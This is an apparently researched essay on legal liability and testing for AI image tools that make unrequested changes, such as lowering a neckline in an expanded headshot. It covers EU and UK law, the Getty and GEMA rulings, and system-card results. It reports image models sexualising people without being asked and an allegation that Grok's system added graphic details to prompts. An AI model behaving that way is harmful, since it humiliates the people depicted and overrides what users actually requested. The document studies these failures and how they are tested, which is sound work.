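French courts recognise a similar right to one's image, based on the Civil Code's protection of private life. English law has no such general right, so a person must bring a claim under data protection, defamation or misuse of private information. Defamation requires serious harm to someone's reputation, which an image altered to show an open blouse would rarely cause.

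All these claims are easiest to bring against whoever published the picture. In 2022 the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have made some claims against AI companies easier to prove, including claims about discrimination or privacy, but it dropped the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

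### The AI Act's ban on nudification

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that make intimate pictures of real people. According to Cuatrecasas, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The ban applies to both supplying and using such a system.

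Parliament and the member states' governments added the ban with "nudifier" apps in mind, but it also covers general-purpose image tools. Cuatrecasas explains that a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, training or features make the result reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate technical measures to prevent it. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers to prioritise filtering their training data and checking both requests and finished images. Breaking the ban carries the AI Act's highest tier of penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

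The organiser is unlikely to have broken this ban. A user breaks it only by using a system for the specific purpose of making such material, and his purpose was to make the poster taller.

The company behind his tool probably hasn't broken the ban either. A plunging neckline, a bare midriff and a visible bra don't normally show intimate parts, so the pictures of Georgie Purcell and Laraki would most likely fall outside it, though partly exposed breasts may be disputed. The ban doesn't cover lightened skin or erased scars.

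A provider could be liable if its tool accidentally adds nudity, even though no user asked for it. For example, Grok Imagine's "spicy" preset undressed Taylor Swift in a reporter's test. If the preset regularly did this, the result was foreseeable and reproducible, and the company could hardly blame an unusual request. A tool that exposes someone once in ten million edits is a harder case, because "reproducible" could mean that the same input produces nudity again, or only that the tool keeps producing it in some edits. The provider's safeguards would probably matter more than the exact rate.

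The ban may also help people who sue. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Michot and Kristensen count the AI Act's requirements among these. But the injured person must still have suffered a type of damage that the Directive covers.

### Jess Asato's case against SpaceXSI

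A London case may show how far a British court will hold an AI company responsible for its model's design. Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing Grok's maker, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI), for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She says that someone used Grok in January 2026 to make fake pictures of her in a bikini after she had criticised deepfake pornography, as Deccan Chronicle's *UK Lawmaker Says She Is Suing Elon Musk's Company* (2026) reported.

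Users asked for these alterations, but Asato alleges in part that the way SpaceXSI designed and trained Grok enabled it to produce sexualised content.

SpaceXSI's written defence is dated 29 October and became public in November. According to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), the company says it removed the images that broke its terms, including a video of Asato being chloroformed. It argues that reasonable viewers would see the rest as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so she had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. On data protection, it says it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

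The argument about prompts places responsibility on the users who typed them. If the privacy argument succeeds, the remaining pictures didn't infringe Asato's privacy, so there is no wrong for anyone to be responsible for.

English courts have held that false information can be private. In *McKennitt v Ash* (2006), the Court of Appeal said that the question was whether the information was private, not whether it was true. SpaceXSI makes the narrower argument that nobody would believe the pictures. Even if the court accepts this, it would be of little help to a company whose tool had subtly lowered a neckline. Laraki's altered photo was so believable that she wondered whether her bra had been showing all along.

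The argument about prompts would be weak in the speaker's case too, because the organiser's request contained nothing sexual. It may not be fully convincing even in Asato's case. She says that SpaceXSI admits rewriting users' requests "to add its own graphic details" and publishing the results from an account it controls. If the court agrees, some details in the pictures came from the company rather than the users, which would make them much closer to unrequested alterations.

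Asato wants the court to order permanent technical measures that stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. SpaceXSI says she isn't entitled to such an order. The order would make the company change what Grok does with pictures of her for all users, which compensation alone wouldn't require.

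## When does responsibility reach the company that trained the model?

Suppose the organiser's tool came from a small design company that doesn't train models. It pays a larger company for access to an image model, and it built the expand button, the ticked box and the preview around that model. If the speaker wants to complain about the neckline, she can go to either company, and each can blame the other.

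The model trainer could have found the problem before release and reduced it in every tool that uses the model. The design company couldn't retrain the model, but it knew its users would upload headshots, and it could have tested the model on a few hundred or licensed a different one. Both companies also had an excuse for doing nothing. The trainer may supply thousands of developers, many of whom don't edit pictures of people, and the design company may have assumed that a large trainer had already tested something as ordinary as headshots.

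### The US rule for component suppliers

American courts have handled this kind of dispute in cases about valves, chemicals and machine parts. Many follow section 5 of the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, which a Florida Bar article quotes. Under section 5, a supplier is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Otherwise, only the company that made the finished product is liable.

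The rule covers raw materials as well as manufactured parts, according to Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*. The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted it in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), and California judges explain a very similar rule to juries, which Justia publishes as *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*.

The usual justification is that a steel company can't study every product its customers might make, and having to would make steel more expensive for everyone. A general image model has just as many uses. But a car maker shapes the steel, whereas the image model produces the neckline and the design company passes it on.

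#### Is the model itself defective?

A trainer that releases a research model and never recommends it for portraits has a good argument that the model isn't defective. It would say that a low neckline is normal in a picture of a party, so a model can be sound and still draw one sometimes, and that the mistake was to use the model on tightly cropped headshots without a check. This argument is much weaker if the trainer advertises its model for editing photos of people, as OpenAI does when its prompting guide includes a sample request for changing a woman's clothes. Portraits are then an intended use, and a court could fairly judge the model by how it handles them.

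Plaintiff Magazine's *Products liability* describes *O'Neil v. Crane*, a case about asbestos dust on a Navy ship, in which a California appeal court distinguished "building block" products with many uses from products designed for a specific use. The court refused to treat the ship's pumps and valves as protected components. California's Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2012, so relying on it there would be risky. Still, a company that trains a model and sells it specifically for retouching portraits would have trouble claiming that it couldn't have foreseen its use on headshots.

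#### Did the trainer help to build the tool?

Under the Restatement's official comments, a supplier's substantial participation may consist of designing a part specially for the finished product or helping to choose the part. Technical advice alone isn't enough, so a prompting guide that any developer can read wouldn't make the trainer liable for the design company's tool. The answer would probably change if the trainer's engineers had written the hidden instructions behind the expand button, or had tuned the model on the design company's own headshots.

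In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google over her teenage child's suicide. The judge let the product claims against Google go ahead on the theory that it was a component supplier, because the mother alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character Technologies' chatbot. The case settled before she had to prove this, but a company that trains a model can no longer assume that a US court will dismiss such a claim at the start.

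#### Warnings

A component supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own part, not those of the product around it, according to Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* (2021). In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court made an exception for ship equipment that needed asbestos parts to work, but limited it to maritime law. The speaker wouldn't need the exception, because the tendency to draw low necklines is a risk of the model itself.

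The trainer has no contact with the organiser, so it would have to give that warning to the design company. In California, a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass warnings on, but it must show that it actually did so and that this was reasonable. A two-person company that had just connected to the model might not count as knowledgeable.

Justia notes that the component rule doesn't protect a supplier whose part injures someone during its intended use, before anyone builds it into another product. The rule also doesn't protect the trainer if the organiser used the trainer's own website, because the trainer is then the product designer too.

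### The trainer's position under the EU Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive defines a component broadly enough to include an image model. Even a model that runs on the trainer's computers counts if one of the tool's functions can't work without it, as with the expand button.

If a defect in the model makes the tool defective, both companies are liable. The speaker can claim full compensation from either, and the one that pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. She doesn't have to show that the trainer helped design the tool, but her harm must still be of a type that the Directive covers.

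The trainer has a defence if it can prove that the defect comes from the tool's design or from the design company's instructions to the trainer. For example, the trainer should escape liability if the design company's software secretly added "glamorous, fashion photography" to every request and the necklines disappear without those words. It should also escape liability if the design company had ordered a model tuned to produce more revealing pictures. But if the model on its own draws the same necklines from the same headshots, the trainer can't avoid liability merely because the preview was too small, since the preview made the harm more likely but didn't produce the necklines.

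This defence puts the burden of proof on the trainer, which is sensible because the trainer can run the model both ways and the speaker can't. But the trainer would need the design company's hidden instructions to do this, and by then the two companies may be blaming each other in court.

#### Fine-tuning

A design company can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of pictures, for example to make it better at corporate portraits. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. The test for substantial modification is the same as for updates. Fine-tuning a general model on lingerie advertisements would probably meet it, because the change gives the model a new purpose and increases the risk to people in headshots. Fine-tuning it to produce slightly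 sharper backgrounds probably wouldn't.

The company that modified the model can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification didn't affect. This test is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor, but fine-tuning can adjust numbers throughout a network, so there may be no untouched part. Comparing the two models' results would be more useful. If the original model added low necklines to 40 of 200 headshots and the tuned version did so in 41, the fine-tuning hardly mattered. If the number rose from 3 to 40, the design company would have caused most of the problem. A court would still have to decide whether such a comparison satisfies a rule about "parts".

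Responsibility also depends on whether the trainer agreed to the change. The European Union treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A trainer that offers fine-tuning as a paid service, on its own computers, therefore probably stays liable for the result. A trainer that publishes its model under a licence allowing changes has consented in a looser sense, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

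### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer can use someone else's model in two main ways. With a hosted model, the company that trained it runs it on its own computers, and the tool sends each request there. With downloadable weights, the company publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can run a copy.

| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The trainer | The design company or the user |
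| What the trainer can learn about its use | Requests and results, if the terms let it look | Mostly what people report |
| Whether it can check finished pictures | Yes | Only with software that others can remove |
| Whether it can correct the model later | Yes, for everyone at once | It can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
| Who can fine-tune it | Whoever the trainer allows | Anyone with the skill and computing power |

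*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) was an English High Court case about Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion. A witness for the company explained that the model alone could produce unsafe pictures. On Stability's own platform, other software screened both the requests and the results. People who had downloaded the model could alter its code and train it further, so the judge accepted that Stability had less control over what they produced.

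The trainer of a hosted model therefore has less excuse for leaving a known fault in place, and it clearly keeps control of the model in the EU Directive's sense. A trainer that has published a model's weights can release corrected ones but can't make anyone install them, so its position is less certain.

A company that trains a model and publishes its weights is still responsible for what it put into them. The design company may have downloaded the model last year and never spoken to the trainer, but if its copy draws low necklines because of the pictures the trainer chose, the fault was there before the download. The download mainly affects what the trainer could have done afterwards to correct the fault.

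#### Free research models

CompVis, a German research group, published the weights of the first Stable Diffusion versions in August 2022. It advised against using them in products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations" because of known limitations and biases, so a design company that ignored this advice could hardly claim it had not been warned.

The High Court of Justice held that Stability was not directly liable for the release of Stable Diffusion, because CompVis had published the weights on its own pages under its own licence. Stability had paid for the computing power, worked with CompVis on the model and announced the launch with links to the download pages. But Getty had chosen not to argue that the two were jointly liable, so the judge didn't decide whether a company that funds a model can share responsibility for it. The result might have been different if Getty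 had made that argument. Two weeks before the launch, an engineer who apparently worked at Hugging Face, which hosted the weights, had warned Stability's staff that people might make "horrible things" with the unprotected model and blame Stable Diffusion.

The EU Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably cover a university group that publishes a model for other researchers, but not a company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its paid service, because that is still a commercial activity. Whether a model counts as open source could also be disputed if its licence bans certain uses, as the CompVis licence did.

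The exemption doesn't protect a design company that builds an exempt model into a commercial tool. The company is liable for the model's defects as well as its own. The speaker can still sue the design company, but a company that chose the model because it was free can't share the damages with the trainer.

### The Getty watermarks

The Getty case also produced the most useful court ruling so far on output that users didn't ask for. Getty Images and its subsidiary iStock put a watermark on the photos they display online, and customers must buy a license to get a clean copy. Stable Diffusion was trained on some of these photos, and it sometimes generated pictures with a garbled version of the watermark, which both sides agreed nobody would want.

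Stability argued that users controlled the model and were responsible for its output. The judge accepted part of this, based on the evidence of Hany Farid, a computer scientist who testified for Getty. Farid said that a more detailed request gives the user more control, but that the user has no say over the training pictures or the filters. He said he places every pixel when he paints by hand in Photoshop, but with an AI model, "at some point I push a button and I lose control".

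The High Court of Justice concluded that only Stability had any meaningful control over the watermarks. Stability had trained the later versions from scratch and chosen how to filter their training pictures. Its expert witness guessed that the watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove Getty's marked photos. The judge said that terms making users wholly responsible for their pictures couldn't change who controlled the watermarks. She distinguished the watermarks from pornography and violent images, which users may deliberately request. She also rejected the idea that users became responsible by typing "news photo", although Stability considered realistic pictures of events outside the model's intended scope.

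Most of this reasoning applies to the speaker's case. The organiser didn't want a plunging neckline, just as Stability's users didn't want a watermark, and he had no influence over the training images that led the model to draw one. If his tool ran on a hosted model, the trainer could also have checked the result. If the company that trained the model blamed the organiser for the neckline, it would be making nearly the same argument that Stability lost.

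The ruling is less useful for deciding whether the company should pay. The court had to decide whether Stability had used Getty's trade marks in its business, which doesn't depend on carelessness or on whether a safer design existed. Getty only had to prove that each version of the model had generated at least one such watermark in the United Kingdom. In a claim for a defective product, one bad neckline in a million images would prove very little.

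The judge also assumed that most users would throw away a picture with a watermark and try again, but the organiser kept his and printed it. The judge's reasoning explains why the trainer is responsible for generating the neckline, but it doesn't excuse the organiser for publishing the picture.

Getty's victory was small. According to Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025), Getty's claim over identical trademarks succeeded only for iStock watermarks generated by the first versions of the model, which Stability had offered through its DreamStudio website and developer API. The claim failed for the Getty Images name, partly because the lettering was too distorted. Getty also won on some marks that were similar enough to its own to confuse people.

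Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reported that the judge refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks but allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright question. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* noted that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission. Getty took its appeal to that court in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty's appeal concerns whether Stability infringed its copyright, so the court need not decide who controls unwanted output.

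### The song lyrics in Munich

A week after the Getty ruling, a German court reached a similar view about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known German songwriters in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that users produce the chatbot's output and are responsible for it, SpaceDaily reported.

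The court disagreed. It said in its press release, published in English in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, that OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them, and that the models generated the specific content. The law firm De Bandt also emphasises that OpenAI fully controlled the architecture and training data.

According to the headnotes to the published judgment, LG München I (2025), the operator is liable because it controls the act, but it can lose that control to a user who provokes the output. Simple requests don't count as provocation. By that standard, the organiser did not provoke the output when he stretched a frame, but the man xAI is suing over Grok did, if the allegations are true. A user who types "make her look amazing" would fall somewhere in between.

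The users in Munich did ask for the lyrics, though, at least in general terms. They left open only how closely the answer would copy the original. The Getty watermarks are therefore closer to an unrequested neckline. In both cases, the law protected a right that a company can infringe without being careless.

The court dismissed GEMA's claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong source, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). A claim by the speaker over an altered portrait wouldn't necessarily fail, because German law protects people's images separately. But the ruling shows that a company can be responsible for an output without owing compensation for every alteration in it.

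OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI music company. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the Suno judgment wasn't final either. Even if both rulings stand, they and the Getty decision won't settle how to divide responsibility between a model trainer and an independent design company, because OpenAI ran its own chatbot and the judge in London compared Stability with its users, not with a company that had built a tool on its model.

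### How contracts move the cost

The two companies in the speaker's case can agree in advance who will pay. That agreement may determine which company ultimately bears the cost, but it doesn't reduce what either owes her.

A trainer usually starts with a usage policy, which lists what developers may not do with the model. These policies commonly forbid sexual images of real people without their consent. As with xAI's terms for users, someone can break such a rule without asking for anything sexual. If that happens, the design company could lose any protection the contract offers, so it should ask for an exception covering output that neither it nor its users requested.

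Contracts also contain indemnities, and sometimes the trainer is the one promising to pay. In 2023 Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI announced indemnities for business customers of their generative AI. These were mainly a response to fears about copyright, and they typically exclude customers who switch off safety filters or knowingly infringe someone's rights. The contract may be narrower than the announcement suggests, covering a design company if the tool copies a photograph but not if it alters a speaker's image in a way that humiliates her. Whether it covers a claim based on her right over her own image depends on how it defines intellectual property.

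Caps on liability can matter even more. Suppose a court orders the design company to pay the speaker $60,000, and everyone accepts that the fault lay entirely in the model. If the contract caps the trainer's liability at the past year's fees of $20,000, the design company recovers at most that amount and bears the remaining $40,000. If it had also promised to indemnify the trainer against all claims about its tool, it would probably recover nothing. But that promise protects the trainer only if the design company can pay. If the design company goes bankrupt and the speaker successfully sues the trainer, the trainer has to pay the speaker despite the contract.

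Under European Union law, a company that builds software into its product can't recover its losses from the software's maker if that maker was a small enterprise and the contract waived the right to recover. This could protect a start-up that trains a portrait model for a large photo app. Large companies that train models don't qualify, so national law decides whether a similar waiver protects them.

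#### What the trainer has to disclose

A design company can't assess these risks if it doesn't know what the model does. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can include large image models, must give tool builders enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation must cover the intended tasks, the usage policy, how to integrate the model, and the type and source of the training data. The duty began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Open-source models are mostly exempt if their makers publish the weights and certain other information.

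The information a trainer must provide doesn't include how often its model lightens skin or lowers necklines. A trainer could describe its training data in general terms, mention "possible biases" and arguably comply. A design company that wants to know how often these changes happen in headshots will have to require the figures in its contract or measure them itself.

Fine-tuning rarely shifts this duty. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. Tuning a model on portraits normally uses a tiny fraction of that. The design company could therefore become the manufacturer of a modified product under the Product Liability Directive while the original trainer remains the only provider under the AI Act.

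The documents could still become important evidence. If the trainer's own tests had shown low necklines on tight headshots and the documents left those results out, the design company could reasonably say it had no warning. If the trainer had disclosed the results and the design company shipped the tool without checking it, the company would have a hard time blaming anyone else.

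## How do AI companies test what their image tools do by default?

A design company that wants to know how often an image model lowers necklines would probably start with the model's system card, where the AI company reports the risks it tested for and the results. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI's older cards cover problems much more like the speaker's than its recent cards do.

### Harmless requests, sexualised pictures

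OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists "unsolicited racy" content as a risk, meaning suggestive pictures made from requests with no sexual intent. An early version of the model sometimes produced them when asked for a shocked woman with her arms folded near her chest, or for two men chasing a woman. This happened with men too, but was most noticeable with women. OpenAI concluded that image models tend to "default to the objectification and sexualization of individuals" unless developers take care to prevent it.

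The date of that conclusion affects what other companies could have foreseen. OpenAI published it in October 2023, less than four months before Nine broadcast the altered picture of Georgie Purcell. The card also cited Steed and Caliskan, who had found that an older OpenAI model put women in bikinis. We can't infer that anyone at Adobe had read the card, but by the time of the broadcast a major competitor had publicly described the same kind of fault.

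OpenAI's remedy was to steer the model away from such pictures. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, checks each finished picture. If it finds the picture racy, the system runs the request again with a method called classifier guidance. At each step of removing noise, the software works out which small changes would make the unfinished picture look racier, then pushes it the other way. In simplified form:

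change at each step = (direction that fits the request) − *w* × (direction that looks racier)

The number *w* sets how strongly the software steers the picture away from suggestive content. If it is too low, the picture stays suggestive, and if it is too high, the picture may look worse or fit the request less well. Steering would suit generative expand better than refusing, because the organiser's request was fine and he only needed a different result.

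OpenAI measured a rate of 0.7% with its safeguards in place, using requests it had chosen because they sounded harmless but might still cause the problem. Some came from early users, and GPT-4 wrote others because natural examples were hard to find. The rate for ordinary requests was presumably lower. But OpenAI gave neither the rate before it added the safeguards nor the number of requests, so we can't tell how much the safeguards helped or how precise the figure is. If there were 1,000 requests, for example, 0.7% would be seven pictures, and the true rate on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%.

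#### What the classifier missed

The steering starts only if the classifier detects something. OpenAI tested its classifier on 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive area, and the first version caught one. The company then cleaned up the classifier's training data and added harmless pictures with a racy patch pasted in, covering a fifth of the image. The improved classifier caught 41. It had processed only the centre of each picture, and when OpenAI ran it on three separate crops, it caught 50.

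That last improvement matters for the organiser's poster, a tall picture with all the invented clothing at the bottom, because a check that looks only at the centre could miss part of the clothing. A product designer who buys a check from another company should ask which parts of the picture it examines.

The final classifier also wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless pictures in another test set. In the earlier worked example, a 10% false alarm rate outweighed the benefit of the output check, because each alarm wasted a minute of a user's time. OpenAI's system redraws the picture without asking the user to do anything, so a false alarm mainly uses extra computing time. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in OpenAI's design even though it was too high in the worked example.

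### Who appears when the request doesn't specify

OpenAI also found that, by default, DALL·E 3's pictures disproportionately showed people who looked White, female and young, and who matched conventional ideals of beauty. OpenAI illustrated the point about beauty with examples but didn't measure it.

To vary the people in the pictures, OpenAI had ChatGPT add details to vague requests, and it scored several ways of doing this. The scores are useful only for comparing these methods. Better instructions to ChatGPT raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step by another model raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. That may have been a sensible choice, since people dislike waiting for pictures, but the company knew of a default that did better on its own test.

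Rewriting users' prompts could also go wrong. When a user asked for a kingdom of tiny potato kings, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young White woman with freckles to the potato citizens.

#### Two ways to measure variety

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested both models with requests that named no gender or race, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and ran each request 20 times.

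The simpler measure is the share of requests with varied output, meaning that at least one of the 20 pictures differed from the rest. Nineteen men and one woman count as varied, and so do ten of each. The other measure, Shannon entropy, can tell these apart. For *k* categories with shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

Twenty men give an entropy of 0, ten men and ten women give 1, and nineteen men and one woman give about 0.29. These are the results for pictures of one person:

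| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Share shown as men | 86% | 79% |
| Requests with varied gender | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Share shown as White | 90% | 67% |
| Requests with varied race | 52% | 85% |
| Entropy for race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Share shown with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Requests with varied skin tone | 61% | 96% |
| Entropy for skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |

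The newer model did better on every measure, but its results for gender were still poor. For 54% of the requests, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. A single pool of pictures with 79% men and 21% women would have an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reported 0.27, apparently because it calculated entropy for each request and then averaged. The low average suggests that the model drew some kinds of people nearly always as men and others nearly always as women, rather than drawing a woman about one time in five for every request.

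OpenAI's two cards also report opposite results for DALL·E 3, which leaned towards women in the 2023 card and showed men 86% of the time in the 2025 card. Different requests probably explain most of the gap. Early users asked for whatever they liked, while the later test used a list that included jobs such as doctor. A company can therefore make a default look quite different, even unintentionally, by changing the test requests.

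#### When the right amount of variety is zero

Variety is a reasonable goal when someone asks for a picture of a doctor, but when someone uploads a photo of a particular doctor, her skin tone should stay the same. OpenAI did test one situation that has a factually correct answer. It asked for pictures of groups such as the American founding fathers and checked whether they matched the people's known characteristics. The new model scored 97% and DALL·E 3 scored 92%. This test would catch the kind of mistake that Google's Gemini app had made a year earlier.

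The same idea would work for uploaded photos, because testers can compare each edited photo with the original. OpenAI acknowledged that without safeguards the new model could alter such photos "in ways that could be detrimental to the people depicted". But the results it published about uploads concern forbidden pictures and child protection. OpenAI did not report how often the model lightened skin or changed faces.

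### OpenAI's newer cards test hostile requests

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, reports a test in which the company generated 3,112 pictures from requests designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader marked 685 of them as breaking OpenAI's rules. The checks on the request and the picture would have stopped 658 of those, so 27 unsafe pictures, or 0.9% of all the pictures generated, would have reached the user.

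OpenAI also tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing. In this mode, only 464 of 6,944 pictures broke the rules, but the checks missed a larger share of them, and 58 would have got through. That is 0.8% of all the pictures, almost the same as in the ordinary mode, which produced rule-breaking pictures more often and relied more on the checks to stop them.

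OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares two new models with Images 2.0 on the same hostile requests. The new models showed unsafe pictures in 1.09% and 1.41% of cases, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. In April, the rate for Images 2.0 was 0.9%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse, since OpenAI may have changed the requests or the way it graded and counted the pictures. Percentages from different cards therefore can't be compared as if they came from one test.

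In the September comparison, OpenAI gave every model the same requests, so it could use a paired test, which compares two models only on the requests where their outcomes differed. No difference in the share of unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant. In the sexual category, the rates were 0.52% and 1.04% for the new models and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four unsafe pictures from 193 requests. Even if the best new model avoided three of the old model's four failures and added none, a gap at least that large would arise by chance a quarter of the time.

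The design company can learn little about headshots from these tests. Unlike the organiser's harmless request, the test requests were hostile by design, as OpenAI stresses. The checks are also designed to catch pictures that break OpenAI's policies, so like a nudity filter they would probably miss most unrequested alterations. A model could therefore pass nearly every test in the 2026 cards and still make an unrequested change that spoils the speaker's poster.

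Neither card reports results for harmless requests, for who appears by default, or for unrequested changes to uploaded photos. OpenAI may have tested more than it published. It says Images 2.5 keeps more of an image's details when users change the setting or style, and it presumably has measurements to support this. OpenAI also explains that its attention has moved because newer models are more realistic and could make more convincing sexual or political fakes of real people. That is a good reason to add tests for hostile requests, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped publishing the older kind of result.

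### What the other companies publish

Google has published more about editing, though mainly about how much people like the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for the image model also known as Nano Banana 2, reports tests in which people compared edited pictures side by side. Google turned their choices into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. For edits of characters, the model scored 1,049, compared with 952 for the original Nano Banana. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means raters would prefer the newer model's picture about 64% of the time.

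Preference ratings don't measure how often a model makes unwanted changes. If two models give someone a new background and one also smooths her skin, a rater might well prefer the smoother face. Google DeepMind admits that characters in the output don't always match the input picture, but doesn't state how often this happens. The image model's card describes several kinds of safety testing without giving results, and refers readers to the card for the underlying language model. The safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* measure text answers, including answers about pictures, so they don't show whether an image tool alters someone's neckline.

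Google has also looked for sexualisation that isn't obviously explicit. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers a separate image model from 2025, lists "over-sexualization" separately from explicit content. It reports that Imagen 4's results on this group of tests were "similar to or better than" Imagen 3's. A separate team tested how the model represented people. These tests cover the right subjects, but a design company can't calculate anything from that comparison.

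In November 2026 Google moved its Google Pics editor to a newer model, Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google said the update makes fewer unrequested changes to the things around an edit. Gangwar gives no figures, so the reduction could be small, for example from 20% to 19%.

Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX models, has published a test that comes closer to what Rhiannon Morgan would need. In its 2025 paper on FLUX.1 Kontext, the company edited pictures of people several times in a row and used a face recognition program to measure how much each face had changed from the original. But a face that has lost a scar or been lightened may still get a high similarity score. The company also released 1,026 editing tasks based on 108 pictures, including personal photos.

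Adobe says its AI features go through an ethics assessment before release. But it doesn't appear to have published failure rates for generative expand, and Meta doesn't appear to have published any for Muse Image. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 covers topics such as refusals and honesty in text.

| Company | Published results for harmless requests | Published results for edits of photos |
|---|---|---|
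| OpenAI | Sexualised pictures (2023); gender, race and skin tone (2025) | No rate for unrequested changes |
| Google | Comparison with an earlier model on over-sexualisation | Raters' preferences |
| Black Forest Labs | None known | Likeness of faces after repeated edits |
| Adobe, Meta, xAI | None known | None known |

Any of these companies may have tested more than it published, but a design company choosing a tool for headshots can't tell from these documents which model is least likely to undress a speaker in their photo.

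### Who is supposed to control a default

Some companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own firm rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and are defaults that the developer or user can override, sometimes just through context. The developer of an expand tool could therefore instruct the model to continue any visible clothing and add nothing revealing. The organiser could still ask for a ball gown if the developer allowed it. If neither mentions clothes, the model follows its default.

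Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, divides control similarly. Businesses that build on Claude can change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the business's limits. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect the unspoken standards behind a request. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed presumably doesn't want the whole program rewritten in another language. Likewise, someone who wants a taller photo presumably wants the shirt in it left unchanged.

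Neither ranking includes the speaker. Both companies tell their models to consider harm to other people, which gives her some protection, but only the organiser or the design company can tell the tool not to alter her face.

These rules also describe how a company wants its tool to behave, and only a test can show whether it does. A language model that rewrites the organiser's request could follow every rule, and the image model could still draw the neckline.

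### Twitter's test of a default it had already shipped

Twitter is the best-known example of a company that tested a visual default and published the results. From 2018 it cropped photo previews with software that predicted where people would look first, based on eye-tracking data, and centred the preview there. In September 2020 users noticed that the previews seemed to favour White faces. One user posted tall pictures with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the previews showed McConnell. Twitter replied that it had checked for bias before launch and found none, but it hadn't published that check.

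Twitter researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra then ran a larger test, published in May 2021 as *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They paired photos of well-known people at random, placed each pair side by side, and recorded which photo the software chose across thousands of pairs. Compared with an even split, the software favoured women over men by 8% and White people over Black people by 4%. The gap was 7% between White and Black women and 2% between White and Black men.

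Users had also complained that the software cropped photos of women to focus on their bodies. The researchers examined 100 photos of each gender and found about three in each group where the crop missed the head, usually because it centred on something like the number on a sports shirt. They found no sign of the problem, but 100 photos is too few to rule out a rare one. If the software had centred on the chest in 2% of women's photos, a sample of 100 would have included no such crop about 13% of the time.

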